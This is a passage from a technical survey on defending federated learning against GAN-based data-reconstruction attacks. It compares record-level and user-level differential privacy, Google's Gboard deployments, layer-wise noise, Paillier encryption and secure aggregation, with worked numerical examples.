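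In federated learning, a participant can run DP-SGD locally and upload the result. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring ε down to single digits, but say that their attack would still work. They did not test this, but the arithmetic of DP-SGD supports their claim. Suppose the 60,000 MNIST digits are processed in groups of 600, with $C$ = 1 and σ = 4. A single handwritten 3 adds at most 1 to the gradient sum in any direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so the noise hides it well. But the group contains about sixty 3s. If their gradients all pointed the same way, they could add up to 60, fifteen times the noise's standard deviation. Real gradients are less aligned, but the part the 3s have in common still adds up while the noise stays the same. A classifier learns this common part, and the attacker's generator needs it too.

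### Why hiding a record does not hide a class

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record. For Abadi and colleagues, one record is one image with its label. To find out what the guarantee covers when a whole class goes missing, remove the $k$ records one at a time and apply the definition at each step. With δ = 0 this gives

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in S],$$

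where $D_j$ is the dataset after $j$ removals. This is *group privacy*: a procedure that protects one record at ε protects a group of $k$ records at $k$ε. A participant who trains at ε = 1 on a class of 1,000 images has a guarantee of ε = 1,000 for the class as a whole, which is worthless. With δ above zero the protection runs out much sooner, because by the general formula δ grows to $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this passes 1 at the eleventh record, and from there on the inequality holds whatever the procedure does.

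Group privacy gives only an upper limit on leakage, so a limit too high to be useful does not prove that an attack will succeed. But the definition of differential privacy also sets a minimum budget for learning a class that only the victim holds. Suppose that training has a 0.9 probability of producing a model that recognises the class when the victim's $k$ records are included, and a 0.001 probability when they are not. If δ = 0, the definition requires 0.9 ≤ $e^{k\varepsilon}$ × 0.001, so $k$ε must be at least ln 900, or about 6.8. Lowering ε until $k$ε is well below 6.8 therefore also stops the model from learning the class, which matches what Hitaj and colleagues found at 0.01.

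Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their GAN attack does not break differential privacy. Record-level noise keeps an attacker from finding out whether a particular photograph of Alice was in the training set, but it was never meant to hide what Alice looks like if every photograph in the class shows her. They compare this to encryption that is secure against an eavesdropper who can choose messages to encrypt but not against an active attacker. Such encryption is sound but unsuitable when active attackers are present.

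The record-level guarantee for a person's photographs as a group weakens as their number grows. The AT&T collection has ten photographs of each person, so record-level training at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 would protect each person's photographs together at ε = 1, a respectable guarantee. Someone with thousands of photographs on their phone would need an ε so small that the noise would overwhelm the updates. The alternative is user-level differential privacy, which protects the participant's whole dataset as a unit.

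### What record-level noise costs

Record-level noise protects records, but how much it reduces the model's performance depends heavily on the task. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) measures this loss for federated training on hospital data. Five care units with a combined 466,351 admissions used FedProx to train a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital, with and without DP-SGD in each unit.

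| | Without noise | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC (chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived) | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who died) | 0.221 | 0.139 |
| Recall (share of deaths that the model flagged) | 0.443 | 0.674 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy | 0.958 | 0.910 |
| Training time (seconds) | 486 | 2,012 |

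The noise only slightly worsened the ranking of patients, within the normal variation between runs, but it made the alarms much less reliable. Out of 1,000 patients flagged by the model trained without noise, 221 died, compared with 139 out of 1,000 flagged by the model trained with it. The figures come from a single run, but the drop in F1 is about four times the standard deviation that the benchmark reports for FedProx across five runs without noise. Computing a separate gradient for every patient made training 4.1 times slower.

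The privacy guarantee was also weaker for the labour and delivery unit (20,337 admissions, ε = 9.12) than for the emergency department (374,252 admissions, ε = 1.19). Training uses each record in a small dataset more often, so the same noise protects it less. Small hospitals, which gain the most from collaborative training, would therefore get the weakest protection.

Results are worse on medical images. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, trained a network with ten participants to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their method simulates an attack on each image beforehand and uses more noise for the images that are easier to reconstruct. At ε = 1, it reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier record-level methods. At ε = 3, it reached 68%, compared with 53% and 61%. However, the privacy guarantee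 is in doubt because their proof treats the noise levels as fixed, although they depend on the private images.

Zheng and colleagues found that record-level noise was effective against a curious server that reconstructs images from gradients. This attack targets individual images, which are what the noise protects. Without noise, most reconstructed X-rays had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.5 to 0.6. At ε = 1, the average was 0.06 with their method and no more than 0.09 with the older methods.

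The same holds for membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) measures this on Texas-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. Without noise, the attacker scored 0.79 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) and the model was 53% accurate. At ε = 8 the attacker's score fell to 0.55 and accuracy to 42%, and at ε = 1 they were 0.52 and 21%. The model was trained in one place rather than by several participants, so the loss of accuracy comes from DP-SGD itself. None of the three experiments included a GAN attack.

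### Releasing a model only once

What a participant can learn depends on the number of models it sees as well as on the noise. In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010) proposed a scheme that releases only one model, four years before GANs were invented. Each party fully trains a classifier on its own data. The parties then average the classifiers, add Laplace noise and publish the result.

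The classifiers are logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and turn the sum into a probability. The noise scale is 2/($n$ελ), where $n$ is the size of the smallest dataset and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. One record has more influence on a classifier trained on few records, so the party with the smallest dataset determines the noise for everyone. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the scale is 0.003 if the smallest dataset has 6,512 records and twice that if it has 3,256.

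Nobody may know the noise, because anyone who does can subtract it. The parties also want to hide their classifiers and the sizes of their datasets from one another. Pathak and colleagues therefore use a curator, who need not be trusted with the data, and additively homomorphic encryption, which lets the parties add numbers without decrypting them. Every party generates its own noise, and the protocol selects the noise of the party with the smallest dataset without revealing which party that is. At the end, the curator and the parties each hold a random-looking share, and the shares add up to the noisy average of the classifiers. The curator and the parties must all follow the protocol and not collude.

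Pathak and colleagues tested the scheme with five parties and 32,561 census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scheme worked best when the parties had datasets of equal size. As ε rose towards 0.4, its error approached that of an ordinary classifier trained on all the data.

A GAN attacker would be in a poor position in this scheme because it sees only one model, after all training has ended. It could contribute a false classifier, but the active attack also needs a later model in which the victim has responded to the falsehood, and the attacker would never receive one. The passive attack would have only one fixed discriminator, a logistic regression. The score of a logistic regression always rises fastest in the same direction, given by its weights, so a generator trained against it would be pushed towards much the same output every time. Nobody seems to have tried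 this, but the reasoning is simple enough to trust.

The protection comes from the single release and the simple model. The noise adds little, because it hides one record, as in the other schemes. This makes the approach hard to apply to deep learning. Shokri and Shmatikov rejected it for neural networks because averaging the networks' parameters does not necessarily give a better model. Two separately trained networks may detect the same feature with different neurons, and neither neuron may detect it in the averaged network. Federated learning avoids this problem by averaging often, which keeps the participants' models close to one another. But each round also gives the attacker a new discriminator, and 20 rounds were enough for the attack to succeed in Huang and colleagues' ten-participant experiment.

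## User-level differential privacy

User-level differential privacy uses the same (ε, δ) inequality as record-level differential privacy, but the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by one participant's whole dataset instead of one record. Hitaj and colleagues mention this option, but the scheme they attacked did not use it.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage et al., 2017) uses user-level differential privacy because its intended application is phone keyboards that predict the next word. One person contributes thousands of examples and may type the same private phrase many times, so a guarantee that covers only single records would not protect them adequately.

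### Clipping the whole update

Their method changes Federated Averaging as follows:

1. The server picks each participant at random with the same small probability, so that about $n$ take part in a round.
2. Each of them trains locally and measures the length of its whole update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all parameters. If the length exceeds a limit $S$, the participant scales the update down to $S$.
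3. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every parameter and divides by $n$. The noise multiplier $z$ sets the strength of the protection.
4. The server adds the result to the shared model and records the privacy cost of the round.

If $\Delta_k$ is participant $k$'s update, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1n\left(\sum_k \Delta_k\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)+\mathcal N(0,z^2S^2I)\right).$$

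DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example. In user-level differential privacy, each participant instead clips its whole update once, after all its local steps, so the most it can change the sum of updates is the same whether it has ten photographs or 10,000.

The noise on the average has standard deviation $zS/n$ per parameter. The table gives this value for $z = S = 1$ and the digit network from the first section, which has 1,663,370 parameters. The length of the noise is its standard deviation times the square root of the number of parameters.

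| Participants per round | Most one participant can move the average | Noise per parameter | Length of the noise over all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 129 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |

The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. With ten participants, the noise is over a hundred times that long, and the network would probably learn nothing. McMahan and colleagues found that noise with $z = 1$ destroyed their language model's accuracy even with 100 users per round. With 10,000 participants, the noise is about an eighth of the maximum length, which the average reaches only when all the participants' updates agree.

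In both rows, the noise per parameter equals the most that one participant can contribute to the average. One participant's change is therefore as hard to detect among 10,000 participants as among ten. If all 10,000 push in the same direction, the average can move by 1, while the noise in that direction is 0.0001. The model therefore learns patterns that many participants' data share, but has trouble learning those found in only one participant's data.

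Random selection protects people because nobody else can be sure who took part in a given round, but averaging over more participants weakens this protection because the server selects a larger share of users. With a million users and $z = 1$, selecting 1,000 per round gives ε = 1.39 after 10,000 rounds, and selecting 10,000 gives ε = 8.49.

### A class that only one participant holds

Suppose that only the victim holds examples of class $a$. Training without the victim might still produce a model that recognises the class by luck, say with probability 0.01. The definition of differential privacy limits the probability when the victim takes part:

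$$\Pr[\text{model learns } a \text{ with the victim}]\le 0.01\,e^{\varepsilon}+\delta.$$

Ignoring δ, which is normally tiny, the limit is 0.027 at ε = 1, 0.074 at ε = 2 and 0.55 at ε = 4, and it reaches 1 at ε = 4.6. At ε = 8 the right-hand side is almost 30, so the inequality sets no limit on the probability. Applying the definition to the opposite event, that the model fails to learn the class, gives a limit of 0.9997, which is no more useful.

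A strong guarantee blocks the GAN attack by stopping the model from learning the class. The guarantee also covers the attacker's generator, which learns only from the released models. If the generator would draw a recognisable image of Alice with probability 0.01 when she does not take part in training, then at ε = 1 it does so with probability at most about 0.027 when she does. The accounting adds up the privacy loss from every round, so the limit holds even against a participant who keeps every version of the shared model.

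The limit also holds for the active attack, because clipping caps the victim's next update at $S$ no matter how much the false label enlarged it.

User-level differential privacy also makes the model less useful to the victim. In Hitaj and colleagues' experiment with 41 participants, user-level privacy at ε = 1 would have protected all 40 faces, but the model would have recognised hardly any of them. A face recogniser trained this way is useless, however many participants there are, because each class comes from a single participant. Similarly, when the participants are hospitals, the protected unit is the whole hospital, so the model cannot reliably learn a disease that only one of them treats, even though learning about rare diseases is a good reason to join a federation.

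The protection weakens when several participants hold the class. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, nine honest participants held the target digit. At ε = 1, removing all nine can multiply the probability of any given training result by up to $e^9$, about 8,100, so the definition sets no useful limit on what the model learns about the digit. A generator can then imitate the digit, but its images show what the nine people's handwriting has in common.

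When a class has only one owner, the inequality supports Hitaj and colleagues' view that noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruins the model. A user-level guarantee can leave the model accurate if the class has thousands of owners, and the attacker then learns little about any one of them.

### Accuracy and the number of participants

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) measured how many participants user-level differential privacy needs. Each participant held 600 MNIST images of handwritten digits, usually showing only two different digits. The server added the noise. With ε fixed at 8, training stopped when δ reached a set limit.

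| Participants | Limit on δ | Rounds of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 412 | 96% |
| 100, without noise | – | 380 | 97% |

With 100 participants, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, long before the model had finished learning. Geyer and colleagues still considered 78% accuracy worthwhile, because participants with two kinds of digit could not come close to it on their own, and suggested that several hundred hospitals might benefit. About a fifth of the participants held each digit, so no class depended on a single participant.

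The experiment has two weaknesses. MNIST is too small for 1,000 participants with 600 images each, so Geyer and colleagues gave the same images to several participants. They also set the clipping limit to the median length of the updates without adding noise to the median, which they admit, strictly speaking, violates privacy.

McMahan and colleagues' study of language models, published at about the same time, used public Reddit posts by 763,430 users. Their network had 1.35 million parameters and predicted the next word from a 10,000-word dictionary.

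| Noise per parameter | Users per round | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – | 17.62% |
| 0.003 | 5,000 | 4.63 | 1.15 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 1,667 | 2.31 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 1,250 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

The first private model lost only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, but needed about 60 times as much computation as the model without noise. At ε = 4.63, the upper limit on the probability of learning one user's class is just over 1, so it rules nothing out. Reducing ε to 2.31 lowers the limit to 0.10 but loses another half a percentage point of accuracy. With a hundred million users, the most accurate of these models would have ε = 1.15 and a limit of 0.03.

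The accuracy figures are estimates, because McMahan and colleagues trained with about 100 users per round and the noise level that a larger group would have needed. They justified this by comparing runs with 100 and 1,250 users, which gave almost identical learning curves. The estimates are reasonable, but training with 5,000 users per round would have been a stronger test.

### Google's keyboard

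Google later added user-level privacy to its Android keyboard, Gboard. The 2017 accounting depends on random selection, which is impractical there because phones can train only when they are charging and connected to an unmetered network. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement called DP-FTRL. A timer on each phone limits how often it takes part, and the server correlates the noise across rounds. The shared model is its starting point plus the sum of all updates, so less noise builds up if the noise in each round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

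Xu and colleagues deployed more than twenty language models with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. A new US English model came within half a percent of the non-private network it replaced in both accuracy and the share of suggestions users picked. Pretraining on public web text cut about 1,000 rounds from the training on private data.

Google states most of these guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which uses a single number, ρ. Smaller values are stronger. The definition uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, whose order α determines how much weight it gives to the outputs where they differ most. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α above 1, the divergence of order α between its outputs with and without one participant is at most ρα. From this follows a limit on the same event as before. If the model learns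 the class with probability $p_0$ without the victim and $p_1$ with the victim, then for every α

$$p_1\le e^{(\alpha-1)\rho}\,p_0^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

The best choice is $\alpha=\sqrt{\ln(1/p_0)/\rho}$, which gives

$$p_1\le\exp\!\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p_0)}-\sqrt\rho\right)^2\right)$$

as long as ρ is below $\ln(1/p_0)$. For $p_0$ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.32, this is exp(−(2.146 − 0.566)²), or 0.08.

The next table applies both limits to five Gboard models, with $p_0$ = 0.01. The last two rows come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which compares Google's newest system with a model in production. The ε values in those rows follow from ρ by the standard conversion for Gaussian noise.

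| Model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit from ε | Limit from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, 2023 | 0.32 | 5.13 | none | 0.08 |
| German, 2023 | 0.89 | 9.01 | none | 0.24 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 0.99 | 9.56 | none | 0.27 |
| Production model in the 2026 comparison | 0.641 | about 7.5 | none | 0.16 |
| New system, 2026 | 0.215 | about 4.1 | about 0.6 | 0.06 |

Going by ε, four of the five models could learn anything from a single phone. The limits from ρ are much tighter for the same noise. The ε values in the table are for a δ of one in ten billion, and they are a poor guide to events with a probability of one in a hundred. The ε values of Geyer and colleagues and of McMahan and colleagues probably understate the protection in the same way, since their noise is also Gaussian. An ε of 8 or 9 is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a deployed system.

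The guarantees are strongest where there are many phones. The US English model for next-word prediction drew on an estimated 15 million phones, each of which could take part at most twice, and ρ was 0.25. The Portuguese model for Portugal drew on about 830,000 phones, each of which could take part up to eight times, and ρ was 1.86, which gives a limit of 0.54.

Better scheduling and better noise have since strengthened the privacy guarantees. For Spanish, lengthening the timer from one day to six was the main reason ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that a better way of correlating the noise cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for one production model, with all other settings unchanged.

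A small federation cannot do the same. Without random selection or correlated noise, each round adds 1/(2$z^2$) to ρ. If ten hospitals all take part in 100 rounds, they need $z$ = 12.5 to reach ρ = 0.32. With $S$ = 1, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 1.25 in every parameter, while the whole average update has a norm of at most 1.

Google's guarantees apply per device, so a person who types on two phones gets weaker protection. They also don't count the modest privacy loss from tuning the training settings. None of these papers tested a GAN attack, so the argument that user-level privacy defends against one is mathematical.

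### Who adds the noise

In the methods described so far, the server adds the noise. Geyer and colleagues call this server a trusted curator. It sees every participant's update, and participants must trust it to add the noise and keep the noise secret. Xu and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server. For two of their models, they also used secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Even then, the server sees the exact sum before it adds noise.

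Participants who don't trust the server can add the noise themselves. If each adds enough independent noise to hide its own update, with standard deviation $zS$, the noise partly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of $zS/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 participants and $z = S = 1$, this is 0.01, a hundred times the standard deviation when the server adds the noise.

Participants can also split the noise between them. Each adds noise with standard deviation $zS/\sqrt n$, so the noise has standard deviation $zS$ in the sum and $zS/n$ in the average, the same as when a trusted server adds it. Each share is too small to hide one participant's update, so secure aggregation must keep individual updates from the server. Enough participants must also add their share. If half of them collude and subtract their own noise, the standard deviation of the remaining noise is about 30% smaller.

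Participants can also add some noise and the server can add more. Only the participants' noise then protects against the server, while both kinds protect against a curious participant.

Trust in the server matters in practice. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word prediction model. They recovered a user's typed words with high accuracy and reconstructed much of their order. Local noise did not prevent this.

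In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues at Google already expected trusted execution environments to play a larger role. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. A key service releases the decryption keys only to programs listed in a public log, and those programs train the model and add the noise inside the protected hardware. Outsiders can read the code and check that it adds the noise.

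Because the server has all the data beforehand, it can also use every phone equally often and space each phone's turns as far apart as possible, which explains part of the improvement in ρ. The operator can no longer read individual contributions, so users have to trust the hardware instead. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

This is no longer collaborative deep learning in the sense of the first section, because participants send encrypted data instead of updates. All training happens on the server side, so phones don't need the intermediate models that a curious owner would use as discriminators in a GAN attack. The owner could still use the finished model.

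### Noise in selected layers

LaDP-FL (Li et al., 2026) is one of the few noise defences tested against a participant with a GAN. Participants add the noise themselves, which Li and colleagues argue protects them from the server. However, the paper's threat model includes a fully trusted server, which could have added less noise for the same protection against other participants.

Before uploading, each participant goes through its network layer by layer:

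1. It leaves a layer without noise if the layer's weights are small, on the grounds that such layers matter little to the predictions.
2. For every other layer, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between its own weights and those of the shared model.
3. It adds Gaussian noise in inverse proportion to the divergence, up to a cap. Layers that closely resemble the shared model get the most noise, because Li and colleagues consider them the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

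In the test, 100 participants trained for 400 rounds, with ten taking part in each. One of them was honest but curious. It had no data for one class that the others held, and it trained a GAN to imitate that class without uploading anything false. Li and colleagues measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images through the features that a standard image network extracts from them. A higher FID means that the fakes are less like the real images, and so indicates a better defence.

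The table shows the two classes that the attacker lacked, birds from CIFAR-10 and the digit 5 from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. "Uniform noise" is the ordinary method, which treats all layers alike. The accuracy columns are for CIFAR-10, first when only the attacker lacks a class, then when every honest participant has just four classes.

| Method | FID, birds | FID, digit 5 | Accuracy | Accuracy, four classes each |
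|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53 | 24 | – | 61% |
| Uniform noise, ε = 0.2 | 145 | 83 | 58% | 30% |
| LaDP-FL, ε = 0.2 | 147 | 94 | 78% | 42% |
| Uniform noise, ε = 0.5 | 77 | 49 | 71% | 35% |
| LaDP-FL, ε = 0.5 | 95 | 72 | 90% | 49% |

At ε = 0.2, LaDP-FL protected the bird images about as well as uniform noise and left the model 20 percentage points more accurate. Even so, with four classes each, accuracy fell from 61% to 42%. Training took about 14% longer than with uniform noise. At ε = 0.5, the model reached 90% accuracy in the easier setting, while the FID for birds rose from 53 to 95. This is evidence against Hitaj and colleagues' view that the attack works whenever the model is accurate, but only for the weaker, passive form of the attack. FID is also a rough measure for handwriting because the network used to compute it was trained on photographs.

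The noise degraded the attacker's images of other classes too, but less. At ε = 0.2, the FID for cars doubled, while for birds it almost tripled.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than ε = 0.2 suggests. It covers one training image in one round, with δ = 0.02. A participant takes part in about 40 of the 400 rounds, and simply adding the budgets gives ε = 8 and δ = 0.8. A guarantee with a δ that large rules out almost nothing. Even within a single round, the group-privacy formula gives no meaningful protection for ten or more images, so there is no guarantee for a participant's whole dataset.

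The guarantee for single images is also in doubt. The layers with small weights go to the server without noise, although they also depend on the private data. The amount of noise on the other layers depends on the private data too, as it does in Zheng and colleagues' method for X-rays.

The experiment is evidence that LaDP-FL hinders one kind of GAN in practice, but a user-level guarantee would not have hidden the target class. All 100 participants except the attacker had data from that class, so the model could have learned it without depending on any one of them.

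## Homomorphic encryption and secure aggregation

Noise protects a participant's data by making the shared model less exact, whereas cryptographic defences keep the values almost exact and restrict who can read them. Most of these defences hide individual updates from the server. A GAN attacker is another participant, who uses a readable copy of the shared model rather than those updates, and most cryptographic schemes still give participants that copy.

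### Adding encrypted updates

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, started from the same scheme as Hitaj and colleagues, the one by Shokri and Shmatikov, but worried about a different attacker. They showed that its uploads could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. In their own system, the participants share a decryption key that the server doesn't have:

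1. Each participant trains on its own data, encrypts its update and sends it to the server.
2. The server adds up the encrypted updates without decrypting them.
3. Each participant downloads the encrypted result, decrypts it and continues training.

The Paillier scheme, a well-known form of additively homomorphic encryption, shows how a server can add numbers that it can't read. The participants choose two prime numbers, keep them secret and publish their product, $n$. To encrypt a number $m$, a participant picks a random number $r$ and computes

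$$c=(1+mn)\,r^n \bmod n^2,$$

where "mod $n^2$" means the remainder after division by $n^2$. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

$$(1+m_1n)(1+m_2n)(r_1r_2)^n=(1+(m_1+m_2)n)(r_1r_2)^n \bmod n^2,$$

because the remaining term, $m_1m_2n^2$, is a multiple of $n^2$ and drops out. The product is therefore an encryption of the sum.

In the hospital example from the first section, the updates of A, B and C, weighted by their shares of the patients, are +0.05, −0.025 and +0.25. In units of 0.025, these are 2, −1 and 10. If the secret primes are 5 and 7, then $n$ = 35 and $n^2$ = 1,225. Negative numbers are encoded by adding 35, so −1 becomes 34.

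| Hospital | Weighted update | Number to encrypt | Random $r$ | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | 2 | 2 | 53 |
| B | −0.025 | 34 | 3 | 187 |
| C | +0.25 | 10 | 4 | 1,024 |

The server multiplies 53, 187 and 1,024 and divides the product by 1,225, leaving a remainder of 964. The hospitals know the primes, so they can find the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, which is 12. Raising 964 to the 12th power modulo 1,225 cancels the random factors and leaves 946, which equals 1 + 27 × 35. The 27 is 12 times the sum, modulo 35, so the sum is 11 (12 × 11 = 132 = 3 × 35 + 27). Eleven units of 0.025 make 0.275, and the new weight is 2.275, the same as without encryption.

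The number 35 is easy to factor, but real systems use primes so large that factoring their product is infeasible. The random $r$ prevents the server from identifying an update by encrypting every plausible one and checking which ciphertext matches.

The server in this system can't even read the shared model. But the participants share a key, so if the server gives one of them the ciphertexts it has received, that participant can decrypt everyone's updates. Participants also need separate secure channels to the server, because otherwise they could intercept and read one another's uploads. If participants take turns, as in Hitaj and colleagues' experiments, one who downloads the model just before and just after the victim's turn can subtract one copy from the other to get the victim's update.

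### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides the updates without a common decryption key. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol designed for phones, which often lose their connection and can usually communicate only through the server.

Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 59, and everyone keeps only the remainder after division by 100.

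| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 37 + 81 = 120 | 20 |
| B | −1 − 37 + 59 = 21 | 21 |
| C | 10 − 81 − 59 = −130 | 70 |

The server adds 20, 21 and 70 to get 111, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 100. It can't tell who contributed what, because any three updates that add up to 11 could have produced the same messages. For example, updates of 5, 5 and 1 with masks of 0, 15 and 16 would also have produced 20, 21 and 70.

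A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own mask value. To avoid sending all these values, each participant publishes a short public key. Each member of a pair combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret. A pseudorandom generator then expands this secret into a mask as long as the update.

If C loses its connection before sending its number, the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. The server gets 20 + 21 = 41, although the updates of A and B add up to 1. To handle this, Bonawitz and colleagues have every participant split its private key into shares beforehand and distribute them to the others. Any $t$ participants can reconstruct the key, but fewer than $t$ learn nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key, and the server uses them to recompute the masks 81 and 59 and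 remove them.

C's message may only be late, however, and if it arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks, the server can read C's update. Every participant therefore adds a second mask that only it knows, and splits that mask into shares for the others too. The others reveal their shares of C's second mask if C has sent its update, or their shares of C's private key if it has dropped out, but never both.

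A malicious server could collect both kinds of share by telling some participants that C had finished and others that C had dropped out. In the stronger version of the protocol, the participants sign the list of those who finished and check one another's signatures. They also need a registry of public keys, so that the server can't add fake participants with updates it knows and then subtract those updates from the sum.

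### What every participant still downloads

Neither scheme changes what hospital A has at the end of a round.

| | What the server can read | What every participant can read |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning without encryption | Each update and the shared model | The shared model |
| Homomorphic encryption, as in Phong and colleagues | Nothing | The shared model |
| Secure aggregation, as in Bonawitz and colleagues | The sum of the updates and the shared model | The shared model |

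In all three cases, A finishes the round with the weight 2.275. In a real network, A has all the parameters in readable form, so it gets a better discriminator every round.

Hitaj and colleagues considered secure aggregation ineffective against their attack because the attack only requires that the attacker's local copy of the model has learned the victim's class. They pointed out that the protocol's designers at Google had treated Google as the adversary, not users who attack other users. They did not have access to the working system and ran no experiments with secure aggregation.

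An experiment isn't really necessary, because the encrypted sum equals the ordinary sum apart from rounding. Participants therefore receive the same shared model, and the results of GAN attacks on ordinary federated learning carry over. These include Huang and colleagues' successful attacks on handwritten digits and Wang and colleagues' failed attempt to reconstruct faces among 20 participants. In *POSEIDON*, Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) criticise schemes that encrypt only the updates, since participants who decrypt the model before each round can still infer information about other people's data from it.

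Hitaj and colleagues also claimed, more broadly, that the solutions they had explored using homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without sharing their inputs, would remain open to some forms of their attack. They did not explain which forms. The claim holds for schemes that give participants a readable model every round, but is too broad for schemes that don't.

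### What the server can no longer do

Secure aggregation does protect participants from the server. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on a network that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres, with 14 to 29 patients each, trained the network of about 27 million parameters for 20 rounds.

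Raggio and colleagues tested an attack in which the server tried to infer whether a centre had trained on a particular batch of scans. The server computed the gradient that the batch would produce and compared its direction with that of each centre's update. If one centre's update matched much better than the others, the server inferred that the centre had probably used the scans. The server had the original MRI and CT scans, so the results show close to the worst case.

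| Centre | Attack score without secure aggregation | Attack score with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92–0.99 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.92–0.99 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.92–0.99 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.92–0.99 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.5 is the same as guessing. Raggio and colleagues call all four protected scores near random, which is fair for centres B, C and D. At centre A, however, an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.77. This is probably chance, because the dataset is small and the masks are random, but repeating the experiment would settle it. Secure aggregation did not change the quality of the synthetic scans beyond normal variation.

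Raggio and colleagues also tried to reconstruct MRI scans from the unencrypted gradients and recovered only rough outlines, even when they computed each gradient from a single slice. The main risk that secure aggregation removed in this federation was therefore membership inference. They did not test whether a participant could extract the other centres' data.

The server can still learn things from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model, where the server may find out that at least one person in the group typed a certain word, but not who. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, hiding the source protects little, because everyone may know which hospital it is.

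Encrypting or masking updates also makes an active GAN attacker harder to detect, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't inspect each one for signs of an attack.

Another experiment by Raggio and colleagues shows how much a server can gain from seeing the updates. To simulate sabotage by a participant, they replaced all of centre D's training scans with noise. With ordinary averaging, the synthetic scans at the other centres and at an outside hospital had average errors of 740 to 790 Hounsfield units (the CT scale for density), compared with 87 to 119 normally. When the server instead took the median of the updates for each parameter, the errors were 85 to 131.

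But a server can't compute a median from a sum. The hospitals' updates of 2, −1 and 10 have a median of 2, while 5, 5 and 1 have a median of 5, yet both sets sum to 11 and can produce the same masked messages. Raggio and colleagues describe secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but they tested them separately. Combining them would require a more complicated protocol that computes the median without revealing the updates. The median also gave less consistent results when the noise made up only 10% of the scans, because the poisoned updates then looked like the normal differences between centres. A GAN attacker, who wants the shared model to keep working, may cause equally small disturbances.

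### Training on an encrypted model

Sav and colleagues' system, POSEIDON, keeps the shared model encrypted throughout training. Each of the $N$ parties generates its own secret key, and together they derive one public key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decryption requires all $N$ secret keys. An honest party's data stay secret even if all the others collude, whereas in Phong and colleagues' system a single participant who colludes with the server exposes everyone's data.

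Training works as follows:

1. One party chooses random starting weights, encrypts them and sends them to the others.
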